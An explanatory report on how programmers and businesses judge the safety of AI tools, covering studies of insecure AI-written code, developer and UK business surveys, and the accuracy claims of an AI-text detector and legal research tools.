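Many programmers who never build an AI product now use AI to write ordinary software, such as websites and payment systems. They have to judge whether the code is secure, which is harder than judging whether it works. A programmer can run a login page and see that it lets users in, but she may go years without finding out that it also lets in attackers. For her, the security of AI-written code is close to a credence good, meaning one whose quality is hard to judge even after using it.

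### What 15 engineers checked

For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched 14 of them write code with AI. They classed the six who started work before 2022 as "pre-AI", the four who started in 2022 or 2023 as "AI-era", and the five who started in 2024 or later as "AI-native". These groups are less distinct than they sound, because nobody had more than five years' experience and two of the pre-AI engineers had only two, which is hard to reconcile with a start before 2022.

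In the interviews, engineers described how they handled security and how far they trusted AI. They tended to treat it as a junior colleague whose work needs checking, and most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. Their checks varied a good deal from person to person:

| Group | What individual members said they did |
|---|---|
| Pre-AI | Read through the code before running it, ran an automatic security scanner, reviewed each change separately |
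| AI-era | Tested the software by hand, took away the AI's permission to change files |
| AI-native | Gave the AI written rules on style and errors, looked for passwords stored as plain text, accepted code that ran and passed its tests |

More experienced engineers tended to name particular kinds of attack, while junior ones more often saw security as something to catch in review.

Each engineer then chose a task and worked on it with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, while thinking aloud. They could add a feature that lets users update their profiles, set up a new project, or fix a function that sometimes put uploaded files in the wrong user's folder. Every task involved security, though the instructions did not mention it. The faulty function, for instance, saved all uploads under the same temporary name before moving them. If Ana's upload began just after Ben's, her file could overwrite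 his and end up in his folder. An engineer might fix this as an ordinary bug without noticing that it exposed private documents.

None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the AI, even though some had just described the relevant dangers in the interview. (One passage of the paper puts the number at 12.) Only two caught a security problem not mentioned in the task.

One of the two was an AI-era engineer, among the least experienced in the study. The AI's code for the profile feature took the user's ID number from the incoming request, so anyone could change the number and edit somebody else's profile. The task made this mistake easy to make because it specified that the request would contain the ID. The other was a pre-AI engineer who finished his fix and then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The AI had not mentioned attacks that overload a service with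 requests until he asked, and he admitted he hadn't thought of them.

### From prevention to review

Bappy and colleagues describe this as a move from preventive to reactive security. A programmer who writes password storage by hand has to decide how to protect the passwords. If an AI writes the code and leaves out that protection, she has to notice that it is missing from the finished version. A missing line is usually harder to spot than a wrong one, and by then she may be in a hurry to move on.

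Bappy and colleagues blame the design of the tools more than the engineers. A programmer asks for a function and gets one that works, but the exchange doesn't cover security unless somebody raises it. They cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure AI code.

The study cannot show that AI changed how these engineers treated security, because nobody did the tasks without it. They might have forgotten security when coding by hand too, as programmers often did before AI. The evidence of change comes from the engineers' own accounts, which differed. One said "I become lazy with AI tools", while another said AI sometimes suggested things he hadn't thought of. The stakes were also low, and one engineer who was satisfied with the AI's output in the session said it wouldn't satisfy him at work.

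The "junior colleague" idea is a fairly useful folk theory because it implies that people should review what they get. But people normally mention the risks before giving a junior colleague a risky job, and these engineers did not do so with AI. A junior colleague may also admit being unsure, whereas several engineers complained that AI gives wrong answers with complete confidence.

### Earlier findings

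The best-known experiment on this subject used much older tools. For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at a security conference in 2023, researchers gave 47 people, mostly students, a set of short programming tasks. A randomly chosen 33 could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. The other 14 could not, though everyone could search the web. On four of the five tasks that the researchers analysed, fewer people with AI wrote secure code:

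| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

In the database task, 36 percent of people with AI left their code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form, compared with 7 percent of people without AI. There was no clear difference between the groups on the fifth task, which used the programming language C.

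People who had the AI assistant nevertheless rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did on every task. Those who trusted the assistant less tended to give more secure answers. On the file task, average trust was 1.5 among assistant users with secure answers and 4.0 among those with insecure ones.

The result is less certain than its fame suggests. Only 14 people worked without AI, so the 21 percent figure represents three people. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and accounted for participants' experience, the effect on security just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056).

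Professionals were more suspicious. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 of them between July 2023 and March 2024 and read 190 Reddit posts and comments. Most interviewees distrusted AI code, but few had come across a security flaw in it. One found mistakes in most of the AI code he checked, such as passwords stored without protection, while another rarely saw an obvious vulnerability.

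The code may have been safer than people feared, their reviews may have caught the flaws before they did harm, or the flaws may have gone unnoticed. Almost all the interviewees read AI code before using it, but most mainly checked whether it worked, and one did not check security at all.

Much of the programmers' distrust of AI code came from seeing it fail. They reasoned that if it couldn't be relied on to work, it probably wasn't secure either. This reasoning made people careful when AI often wrote broken code, but as the tools improve, it could lead programmers to trust code because it runs. One engineer in Bappy and colleagues' study said this was her biggest concern, since code can look correct and still be insecure.

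The tools have changed a lot since these studies. Codex often replied in JavaScript when participants asked for C, and they had to copy its suggestions into their own programs. Coding agents can now edit files and run commands themselves. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports a survey of 7,258 web developers, in which the average share of their code written by AI rose from 28 percent in 2025 to 56 percent in 2026.

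Older measurements of flaws are a poor guide to current tools. Klemmer and colleagues cite one test in which 40 percent of the code from GitHub Copilot, an early assistant, was vulnerable, and a 2023 replication in which the rate fell from about 36 to 27 percent. Bappy and colleagues' sessions are much more recent, but they only show what engineers noticed and don't measure how often AI code is flawed.

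A lower rate of flaws in AI-written code may not make software safer, because AI also lets people produce more code. Suppose a team's AI writes 100 pieces of code a week, 36 of them flawed, and reviewers catch three-quarters of the flawed pieces. Nine get through. A better AI writes 200 pieces a week, and 27 in every 100 are flawed, for a total of 54. If reviewers still catch three-quarters, 13 or 14 get through. If the extra work means they catch only half, 27 get through.

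### Why use can rise while trust falls

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them each year. The share using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). But in its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output had fallen in a year from 43 to 33 percent, as The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports. Distrust rose from 31 to 46 percent over the same year, according to Tech Brew (2025).

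People can sensibly use a tool they distrust if checking its work is cheap. Say a function takes an hour to write by hand. Getting a draft from an AI and checking it takes 15 minutes, and half the time the draft is useless and the programmer has to write the function herself. Her average time is then:

15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes

A programmer can save 15 minutes per function with an AI that fails half the time, but the more she uses it, the more of its failures she sees. In a 2025 survey, 66 percent of respondents had been frustrated by AI answers that were almost right. Another 2025 survey covered programmers who use Solidity, a language for blockchain software. It found that 88 percent used AI at least monthly, yet 45 percent distrusted its output.

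The calculation assumes that the programmer will find the fault when she checks the code. That is reasonable when a faulty function crashes or gives a wrong answer, but code with a security flaw can pass the same check. She then loses no time to the flaw, and it harms whoever is using the software when an attacker finds it.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses, appears to show trust recovering spectacularly. Stack Overflow reports that more than 87 percent of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31 percent. But the question had changed. In 2025, people placed themselves on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026, they chose the circumstances in which they trusted AI:

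| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Not for most tasks | 12% |

The 87 percent combines the first four answers. A programmer who somewhat distrusts AI and checks everything would have counted as distrustful in 2025 and as trusting in 2026, so the two surveys can't show whether trust rose. Favourable views of AI rose slightly, from 60 to 62 percent, which suggests that opinion has at least stopped getting worse.

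Use was still high in 2026, at 83 percent according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), but the survey's question about use had also changed. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents volunteer, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own channels, and may not represent all programmers.

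Programmers' use of AI fits the idea that they rely on it where they can check its work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67 percent of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well. Only 20 percent use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake reaches customers at once.

### Code leaking out and flaws coming in

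When Klemmer and colleagues asked what limited the use of AI at work, interviewees talked mostly about the risk of leaking confidential information. They feared that an AI supplier would suffer a breach, or would train on their code and reproduce it for someone else. Either could expose trade secrets or break a confidentiality agreement. Many therefore took code from AI but never gave it their own. Flaws in AI-written code seldom led to restrictions.

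| Worry | Rules it leads to | Products it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential code leaks to the supplier | Bans, limits on what staff may type, client permission | Business versions with privacy guarantees, filters for outgoing requests, models run on the company's own machines |
| AI code contains flaws | Human review and testing before release | Security scanners and testing tools |

About half the interviewees said their company had no AI policy, and the few bans were mainly about privacy. One company had built its own assistant, which filtered each request before passing it to an outside model. Another allowed AI only when clients agreed to share their data. A third required staff to use Microsoft's Bing Enterprise, but the interviewee who worked there used ChatGPT anyway because he thought it performed better. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about 28 percent of respondents said strict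 company rules kept them from using AI agents, though the question didn't cover the reasons for those rules.

Worry about flaws in AI code created less new demand for safety, probably because companies already had ways of dealing with flaws. One interviewee's company put AI code through the same review as human code. A few interviewees wanted AI code to also pass a standard security check before anyone adds it to a product. The worry doesn't always help sell security scanners. One interviewee, for example, liked AI partly because it was cheaper than expensive scanners.

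Companies may feel less need to act on flaws in AI-written code than on leaks, partly because of who is held responsible. A leak can put the company in breach of a contract, and a manager can reduce the risk with one rule. For a flaw, almost all interviewees held the person who had used the AI responsible.

Programmers also weigh security against other qualities. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, surveyed 57 people at one technology company. Respondents valued correctness most overall, and only those in sales put security first, perhaps because they hear about it from customers. Researchers have also rarely asked about checking, which only four of the 35 earlier surveys that Vukovic and colleagues reviewed covered under quality assurance.

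Protecting code from leaks can make flaws in AI-written code more likely. An AI given only a disguised fragment of a program has less information about the rest of the program, and one of Klemmer and colleagues' interviewees gave this as a reason to doubt that AI code was safe. Running a model in-house keeps the code private, but the model can still write an insecure login page, and may do so more often if it is weaker than the outside model it replaces.

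Coding agents worsen this conflict because they work best when they can read a whole project, including files that may hold passwords. One engineer in Bappy and colleagues' study wanted to restrict that access, and another wanted tools that run on ordinary local hardware. Both requests are mainly about preventing data leaks. To reduce the amount of insecure code that coding tools introduce, Bappy and colleagues recommend that the tools automatically review their own output for security. A company that chooses tools only for privacy has no particular reason to ask for that feature.

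## What businesses mean by safe AI and how they buy it

Many of the firms that buy AI employ no programmers and want it for emails, paperwork and advertising. The UK government has studied such firms twice, each time with a large telephone survey and longer follow-up interviews. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the second wave, which included a survey of 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026, 50 follow-up interviews and seven case studies.

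The share of firms using AI had doubled in a year, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*:

| Firm's position on AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it | 16% | 32% |
| Plans to use it | 5% | 6% |
| Has no current plans | 29% | 24% |
| Considers it irrelevant to the business | 51% | 38% |

Even so, only 14 percent of businesses in 2026 considered AI tools highly or critically important to their work. Businesses named mostly practical obstacles. Limited skills or understanding held back 67 percent of firms that used AI and 78 percent of those planning to, while 65 percent of non-users saw no clear business case.

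A manager who considers AI irrelevant has no reason to ask for safeguards, but staff may be using a free chatbot anyway. The first survey could not detect such use because interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned both waves. *AI Adoption Research* (DSIT, 2026) describes the first in detail. In early 2025, interviewers surveyed 3,500 businesses with at least five employees, then spoke to 100 of them again for up to an hour. These longer interviews covered what firms meant by safety. Half as many firms used AI then as a year later.

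When interviewers asked firms to define "safe" use of AI, many talked about security. They usually meant protecting data, though builders and manufacturers also meant preventing accidents with machinery. Most firms said that a person had to check what the AI produced. Some added that safe use must comply with regulations, which many firms found unclear. An architecture practice, for example, wondered who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building's design.

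Human review protects against fewer problems than firms may assume. A reviewer can catch a wrong price in a draft before a customer sees it, but can't prevent a leak of client details that were entered into the chatbot to produce the draft. Preventing leaks requires a rule or setting that applies before anyone starts typing.

In the survey, 84 percent of firms using AI said they applied at least some human input or checking, and 67 percent called it significant. But firms in the longer interviews usually left checking to whoever had used the AI, and only a few had a procedure for it, typically a checklist. One firm that used ChatGPT for blog posts relied on each author to know the subject well enough to spot mistakes. Some firms didn't check ChatGPT's output at all because they saw no need.

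Very few firms had a policy on using AI responsibly, and most had no plans to write one. But many wanted guidance, especially the smaller ones. Their requests included advice on protecting data and a list of approved AI tools with a good reputation. Such a list would spare them from judging safety themselves.

### Leaks for large firms, mistakes for small ones

Large firms (250 or more employees) tended to name data security as their main concern, while firms with fewer than 50 employees more often named accuracy. DSIT does not explain the difference, but much of it probably comes from how firms use AI. Among businesses that used AI or planned to, 53 percent of large ones applied it to human resources, compared with 26 percent overall. Large firms were also more likely to use it in finance and legal work, where staff handle confidential records.

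The smallest firms used AI more for creating content, where mistakes are easy to see. A retailer with fewer than ten employees said AI often got things wrong in emails and articles, which caused trouble over refunds and false advertising. Individual chatbot users also worry most about errors, probably for the same reason.

The possible losses also depend on a firm's size. Suppose a leak costs a firm £10 for each customer on its records, and a mistaken email costs £500 to put right. A leak would then cost a firm with 200 customers £2,000, as much as four mistaken emails, and a firm with 200,000 customers £2 million, as much as 4,000. The larger firm has good reason to think about leaks first, even if they are much rarer.

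Small firms may still worry too little about leaks. In 2024, 27 percent of all firms using AI spent nothing on it. DSIT suggests that they used free tools or features built into software they already had. Free accounts often have weaker privacy terms than business versions, so the firms that worry least about data security could have the least protection. This is a guess, because DSIT did not report which accounts firms used.

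The contrast between large and small firms is approximate. It comes from the interviewers' summary of what 100 firms told them, and 59 of those firms had fewer than 50 employees. DSIT does not say how many firms raised each concern.

### Job losses in other people's industries

Many interviewees thought AI could cause significant job losses across the economy, but many did not expect them in their own industry. Firms in hospitality and transport pointed out that their work was manual or face to face. One small transport company said somebody would still have to collect the goods. Design and professional firms expected AI to help their staff do more.

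People know their own work in detail, including the parts that AI can't do, but they probably know other industries mainly from the news. The belief that AI will cost jobs in other industries but not one's own places the danger with somebody else, like the theory that hackers only go after big fish. It may be accurate for hotels and hauliers, at least for now, but it can't be true of every industry if the wider job losses happen. There were exceptions, such as one very small retailer that said it no longer needed so many staff with AI.

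Job losses can also be hard to see from inside a single firm. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut their firm's employment by 0.7 percent over the next three.

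A cut of that size would be invisible to most small employers. Imagine 14 firms with ten employees each, one of which cuts a single job because of AI. Employment across the group falls by:

1 / 140 ≈ 0.7 percent

AI has eliminated no jobs at 13 of the 14 owners' firms, so those 13 owners may conclude that any losses are happening elsewhere.

This worry also gives firms nothing to ask a supplier for, because no product feature protects office workers in another industry. A shopkeeper who wants better privacy terms, by contrast, can pay more for them.

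### Worries that seldom delay a purchase

Most of the firms DSIT interviewed said their doubts about trusting AI had not prevented or delayed their use of it. A few described exceptions. One transport firm had tested cameras that were supposed to detect people and moving objects around its trucks, found them unreliable and did not install any more. Another firm postponed a purchase to see whether the product would become reliable enough to justify its cost. News reports of hacking had put some others off.

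Customers put little pressure on firms either. Most firms had never heard a customer, client or supplier express an opinion about their use of AI. Firms that had heard opinions usually reported favourable ones, because AI made the firm look modern or seemed likely to lower its prices.

Customers may have said little because they didn't know that AI was involved, for example in writing an email. *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* (2026) reports on a survey of businesses by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which UK regulators work together. About 53 percent of firms said they told users when they were dealing with AI, what its limits were and how to report a problem.

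The IBM developers ranked some risks highly because their clients kept asking about them. Small firms rarely get such questions, so they have less reason to ask their own suppliers about the same risks.

The finding that worry seldom delays AI comes partly from asking firms that already use it, whose worries did not stop them. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) describes a monthly survey of at least 400 small and medium firms for Australia's National AI Centre. The survey asked non-users why they did not intend to adopt AI within a year. Around 65 percent said they distrusted AI's decisions or strongly preferred to keep people in control, compared with 54 percent who considered AI irrelevant.

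The British and Australian results can both be true if doubts stop some firms from using AI at all but have little effect on the rest. The Australian figure also combines two different answers. An owner who enjoys handling her own bookings may want to stay in control no matter how accurate the software is.

### A barrier can be rare and still weighty

DSIT's survey asked all firms what was preventing them from adopting AI, or had prevented them in the past. Only 22 percent named ethical concerns, but 80 percent of those firms called the concerns significant, a higher share than for any other barrier.

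The 80 percent is easy to misread as a share of all businesses. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all firms that had the concern and also considered it significant:

0.22 × 0.80 ≈ 0.18

The same calculation changes the order of the other barriers:

| Barrier | Firms naming it | Of those, called it significant | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
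| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

A firm that has found no use for AI may not see this as much of an obstacle, because it isn't trying to adopt AI. Someone who raises ethics has probably thought about it and has a specific objection. Interviewees talked about jobs and about decisions made by AI, such as whether a hiring tool might be biased. One small builder could not see how AI would help the firm without replacing one of its workers.

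Ethical concerns stop few firms from adopting AI, but they matter a lot to the firms that have them. Cheaper software or a training course would probably not persuade these firms. Among firms already using AI, 24 percent said ethical concerns held back its wider use, including 34 percent of large firms.

The results also depend on the options respondents were given. DSIT's list of barriers to adoption had no entry for data security or distrust of AI. When DSIT asked firms using AI what held back wider use, only 2 percent mentioned confidentiality or data protection. In a YouGov survey of UK small-business leaders, by contrast, 49 percent of those not planning to use AI cited data privacy and security, and 19 percent cited ethical concerns, close to DSIT's figure. The DSIT list alone therefore doesn't show that ethics matters more to firms than privacy.

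### Buying a familiar name

Most firms that use AI buy it ready-made. In the 2025 survey, 71 percent of firms using AI to generate or process text had bought it this way, 14 percent had built it themselves or adapted existing software, and 9 percent had paid someone else to develop it. Buyers said they lacked the expertise to build their own and that ready-made products were cheaper. One small construction firm liked being able to drop a product that didn't work out.

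Small firms often chose by trial and error, while larger ones were more likely to calculate the return on their investment. Both methods can show whether a product saves time, but rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose an AI tool makes a serious mistake once in every 500 answers. The chance that a firm sees none in a trial of 50 answers is:

0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90

The trial will look perfect nine times out of ten. If the firm then uses the tool for 5,000 answers a year, it can expect about ten serious mistakes. A trial is even less likely to reveal a leak.

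One small firm that used AI complained, "You don't know if you're buying something fantastic or not." Some firms responded to this uncertainty by trusting widely used systems or big brands, which they felt were more secure. Others trusted AI in general because they believed developers had tested it rigorously. The Forum likewise found that high-street and medium-sized firms tended to choose familiar products and suppliers, which were not always the best fit for the task.

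Relying on a big brand can be reasonable. A large supplier has a reputation to protect and can afford a security team. If it already stores a firm's email and documents, using its AI tool may give it little new information. The Forum found that buyers also worry about whether a supplier will still exist in a few years, and an established one is more likely to.

But popularity is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the first ten firms test a product carefully and the next thousand copy them, its popularity reflects only ten judgements. Having many users does help reveal obvious faults, since somebody will complain, but it helps less with faults that users can't see.

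A brand name also covers products with very different terms. An owner who trusts a supplier because of its business software may open a free consumer account with the same company and get different privacy terms. Her belief about the supplier could be correct and still lead her to the wrong product.

### Contract terms that only large buyers can change

The Forum's survey found that small and medium firms mostly bought generative AI rather than building it. They often received little long-term support, and they were less likely than larger firms to insist on information about a system's limits before buying. Even so, they reported that their purchases had met expectations.

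This satisfaction says little about safety. A buyer who never asked what a system couldn't do has few expectations for it to disappoint.

Experienced negotiators told the Forum that a few large suppliers dominate and change their contract terms only for very large deals. Smaller buyers may accept one-sided clauses and assess the risks later. Because these accounts came from negotiators, they are better evidence of how suppliers behave than of what small firms think when they sign.

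The cost of negotiating explains much of the imbalance. In DSIT's survey, the typical firm that spent anything on AI in 2024 spent around £2,000. If changing a contract takes £5,000 of a supplier's legal time, the supplier would lose money by negotiating with a customer of that size, but it would still negotiate to win an order worth £2 million.

Suppose a contract limits the supplier's liability to what the customer paid in the previous year. If a firm paid £2,000 that year and a fault in the product costs it £50,000, it can recover at most £2,000. A large buyer might have negotiated a higher limit. The Forum warns that small and medium firms may have to absorb risks like this.

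Assessing the risks after signing can still help the firm decide whether to keep client records out of the system or have someone check every quotation, but it can't change who pays for a failure.

A small buyer may see no point in asking about contract terms it can't change. But asking about a product's limits takes little effort, and the answer can help protect the buyer even if the contract stays the same. For example, a letting agent who learns that a chatbot is unreliable on tenancy law can stop using it for legal questions.

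Larger and more specialised organisations did more of this work in advance. Regulators adopting AI for their own use told the Forum that they traced where data would go and completed data protection assessments. Law firms and their suppliers warned that general benchmarks can mislead because they leave out the judgement that real cases require, and wanted to know how well a system performed on their own tasks.

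### Do 88 percent of firms follow formal standards?

One of the Forum's findings suggests that firms are much better organised than this. In its survey, 88 percent of firms said they used formal standards, such as ISO 42001, on how an organisation should manage AI, or ISO 38507, on how its leaders should oversee it. Yet a year earlier, DSIT's interviewers had found very few firms with any internal policy on responsible AI. ISO 42001 requires an organisation to have an AI policy, so the two findings are unlikely to describe the same kind of firm.

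The 88 percent figure cannot apply to UK businesses as a whole. Only 32 percent of them used AI in early 2026, so at least 56 percent would have to be following an AI standard without using AI. The Forum asked how firms build, buy and use AI, and most of its respondents presumably did at least one of these.

Firm size may also explain part of the conflict. Suppose 95 percent of large firms and 10 percent of all others follow a standard. Large firms make up just under 2 percent of DSIT's sample after weighting to match the business population, so the national figure would be about 12 percent. Under the same assumptions, a survey would produce a figure of 88 percent only if more than nine in ten of its firms were large. The Forum does not report its sample size, mix of firms or recruitment method. But it did include very small firms, and it describes standards as widely used without saying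 that small firms were an exception.

Results can differ widely between samples even on the much simpler question of whether a firm uses AI. The government's telephone survey put AI use at 32 percent in early 2026. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026) reports an Office for National Statistics figure of 35 percent for firms with ten or more employees. ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption* reports that half of small and medium firms in an online survey by the British Chambers of Commerce used AI. The figure was 69 percent among the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed in four countries. Firms that join a business network or answer online questions about technology may be keener on AI than those that answer a telephone survey.

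DSIT's sample also has weaknesses. Only 9 percent of the 38,983 businesses that interviewers called completed the survey. This is less damaging than it sounds, because only 7 percent refused, while interviewers never spoke to anyone at 54 percent of the businesses. DSIT had also removed the mention of AI from its introduction, because some firms without AI felt in early tests that the survey wasn't relevant to them. It weighted the results by size and sector, but weighting can't correct for bias if firms that like technology were more willing to talk. The 100 firms in the longer interviews had volunteered for a second conversation, so if anything they should have been more likely than average to have a policy.

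The way people answered probably matters too. When regulators ask a manager about formal standards, she has a reason to say yes and risks nothing by doing so. She might be thinking of ISO 27001, a common standard for information security, or of a certificate that her supplier holds. An interviewer who asks an open question about policies can follow up to find out what the firm has. On the other hand, DSIT's interviewees may have overlooked general IT or privacy policies that also cover AI, and some firms will have written an AI policy in the year between the two studies.

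Other evidence suggests that the 88 percent figure overstates everyday practice. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) cites research in which only 38 percent of organisations had an AI governance programme. BSI, the UK's national standards body, sells training and certification, so it has a commercial interest in a low figure. The Forum's own survey found that the smallest firms lagged in tracking problems and in telling customers how they used data.

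In the Australian tracker, the most common safeguard was checking AI output before it affected customers, but only about half of the firms using AI did this. Far fewer told customers about their use of AI or gave them a formal way to complain. The share checking output is also well below the 84 percent of British users who reported some human input or checking, but the Australian question was narrower because it specified a definite step before output reached customers, while a person can count glancing over a draft as "some" checking.

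## How vendors answer buyers' worries, and whether their claims hold

Buyers who can't test an AI product or change its contract depend heavily on what the vendor tells them. Vendors have ready answers to the best-known worries. They answer fears about mistakes with an accuracy figure and fears about privacy with a promise not to sell data. Buyers who don't know whom to believe can look for a certificate from an outside body.

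### A detector advertised as 98 percent accurate

Once ChatGPT could write a passable essay, teachers and editors began to wonder whether a person had written what they were reading. Companies responded with detectors of AI-written text (US Federal Trade Commission, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI*, 2025). In 2025 the commission, which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado, an Arizona company that sold one of these detectors.

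Workado charged $49 a month for unlimited use of its AI-text detector. On its website, it promised "98.3% accuracy" on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots, and claimed that the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and Workado took the 98.3% figure from their tests on academic text.

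The detector's main customers were marketers and advertisers, whose writing is rarely academic. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and the model detected only 53.2 percent of the AI-written text.

In its public announcement, the FTC set the advertised 98 percent against 53 percent and compared the product to a coin toss. This is a little unfair to the detector, because 53 percent is the share of AI-written text it caught, and overall accuracy also depends on how well it recognises human writing. If both figures come from the same test, and half the texts in it were human, the model must have recognised about 96 percent of the human texts:

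(53.2 + 95.8) / 2 = 74.5

A coin toss would wrongly flag half of human-written texts as AI-written. But Workado's customers often wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would pass as human, and the detector was close to useless for that because it missed nearly half of AI-written text.

Customers were unlikely to discover this by using the detector. A teacher who pastes in an essay doesn't know whether AI wrote it, so she can't tell whether the verdict is right. A marketer knows that AI wrote his copy, but he will take a green result to mean it reads like human writing.

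The 98.3 percent figure came from a real test of a different job, so it is harder to catch than an invented number. A buyer who asks only whether a vendor has tested its product will get a reassuring answer. It is more useful to ask what kind of material the test used.

### Real citations that don't support the answer

Lawyers have reason to fear AI's mistakes, because courts have punished many of them for citing cases that a chatbot made up. Legal publishers answered with research tools that draw on their own databases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", according to *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford University study that tested such claims.

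The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions and committed to their method before running the test. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42 percent. The journal version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), concludes that the vendors overstated their claims. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but still did so between 17 and 33 percent of the time.

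LexisNexis's promise could be literally true despite these results. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* repeats one of their examples, in which Lexis+ AI presented a legal rule as current and cited the case that had overturned it. The citation was real and the link presumably worked, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would have been wrong. Many buyers probably took "hallucination-free" to rule out wrong answers like this one as well as fake citations.

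Errors of this second kind are common in court filings. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, or 42 percent of the total, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. Most of these filings are weak evidence about the specialist tools, because the people responsible had most often used chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

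Demir's own experiment suggests why a link to a real case is a weak guarantee. He gave language models 5,314 questions about what an earlier case had decided, and in 1,670 of them he replaced the correct answer with a similar one from another case. The models could choose "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a wrong answer in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. A research tool with the same tendency would supply a real case that doesn't fit whenever its search failed to find the right one. (Demir tested models on their own, without a legal publisher's database or safeguards.)

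The products have also changed since 2024. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer features that compare the law in all 50 US states. Westlaw advertises that its version can save "hours or even days", and both publishers claim to reduce the risk of missing a relevant law. The test had 1,647 questions about whether a state had a particular rule on unemployment insurance, with an answer key based on a survey by government lawyers. The team also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, on the same questions.

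| Tool | Correct answers | Share of existing rules it found | Share of its "yes" answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Lexis+ AI missed about seven in ten of the rules it was supposed to find, which is hard to reconcile with its advertising. Westlaw AI missed few rules, but half of those it reported did not exist, so a lawyer would have to check every one and lose much of the time saved.

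The commercial tools may be somewhat better than these scores suggest. The government lawyers had overlooked some rules, and Afane and colleagues corrected the answer key only when they rechecked STARA's apparent errors. The corrections raised STARA's score to 92 percent. The researchers also had to shorten the background in their questions to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit. The test covered only unemployment insurance, which is an unusually intricate area of law.

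A tool that falls short of its advertising can still be better than the alternative. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three smaller legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on 210 research questions. The four AI products scored 79 to 81 percent for accuracy and the lawyers 71 percent, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The lawyers did better on about a third of the question types, mainly those that needed close interpretation.

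ChatGPT matched the legal tools on accuracy but scored lower for citing reliable sources, at 70 percent against their average of 76. Access to legal databases therefore seems to benefit buyers. However, Vals AI (2025) found that ChatGPT cited better sources on questions about the most recent guidance, because it searched the web while legal tools often search only their own collections.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, did not take part, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication. Buyers therefore can't use this test to compare the best-known brands with smaller rivals. Vendors may have good reasons to stay out, and vLex objected that the test did not suit its kind of product. But vendors that can choose their tests can also avoid publishing poor scores.

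### What "we do not sell your data" leaves open

Privacy promises are harder to test because outsiders cannot see what happens inside the company. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, law professor Christakis (2026) compared what five chatbot providers told consumers in their policies, help pages and settings in February 2026. He examined what the companies reserve the right to do but did not audit what they do.

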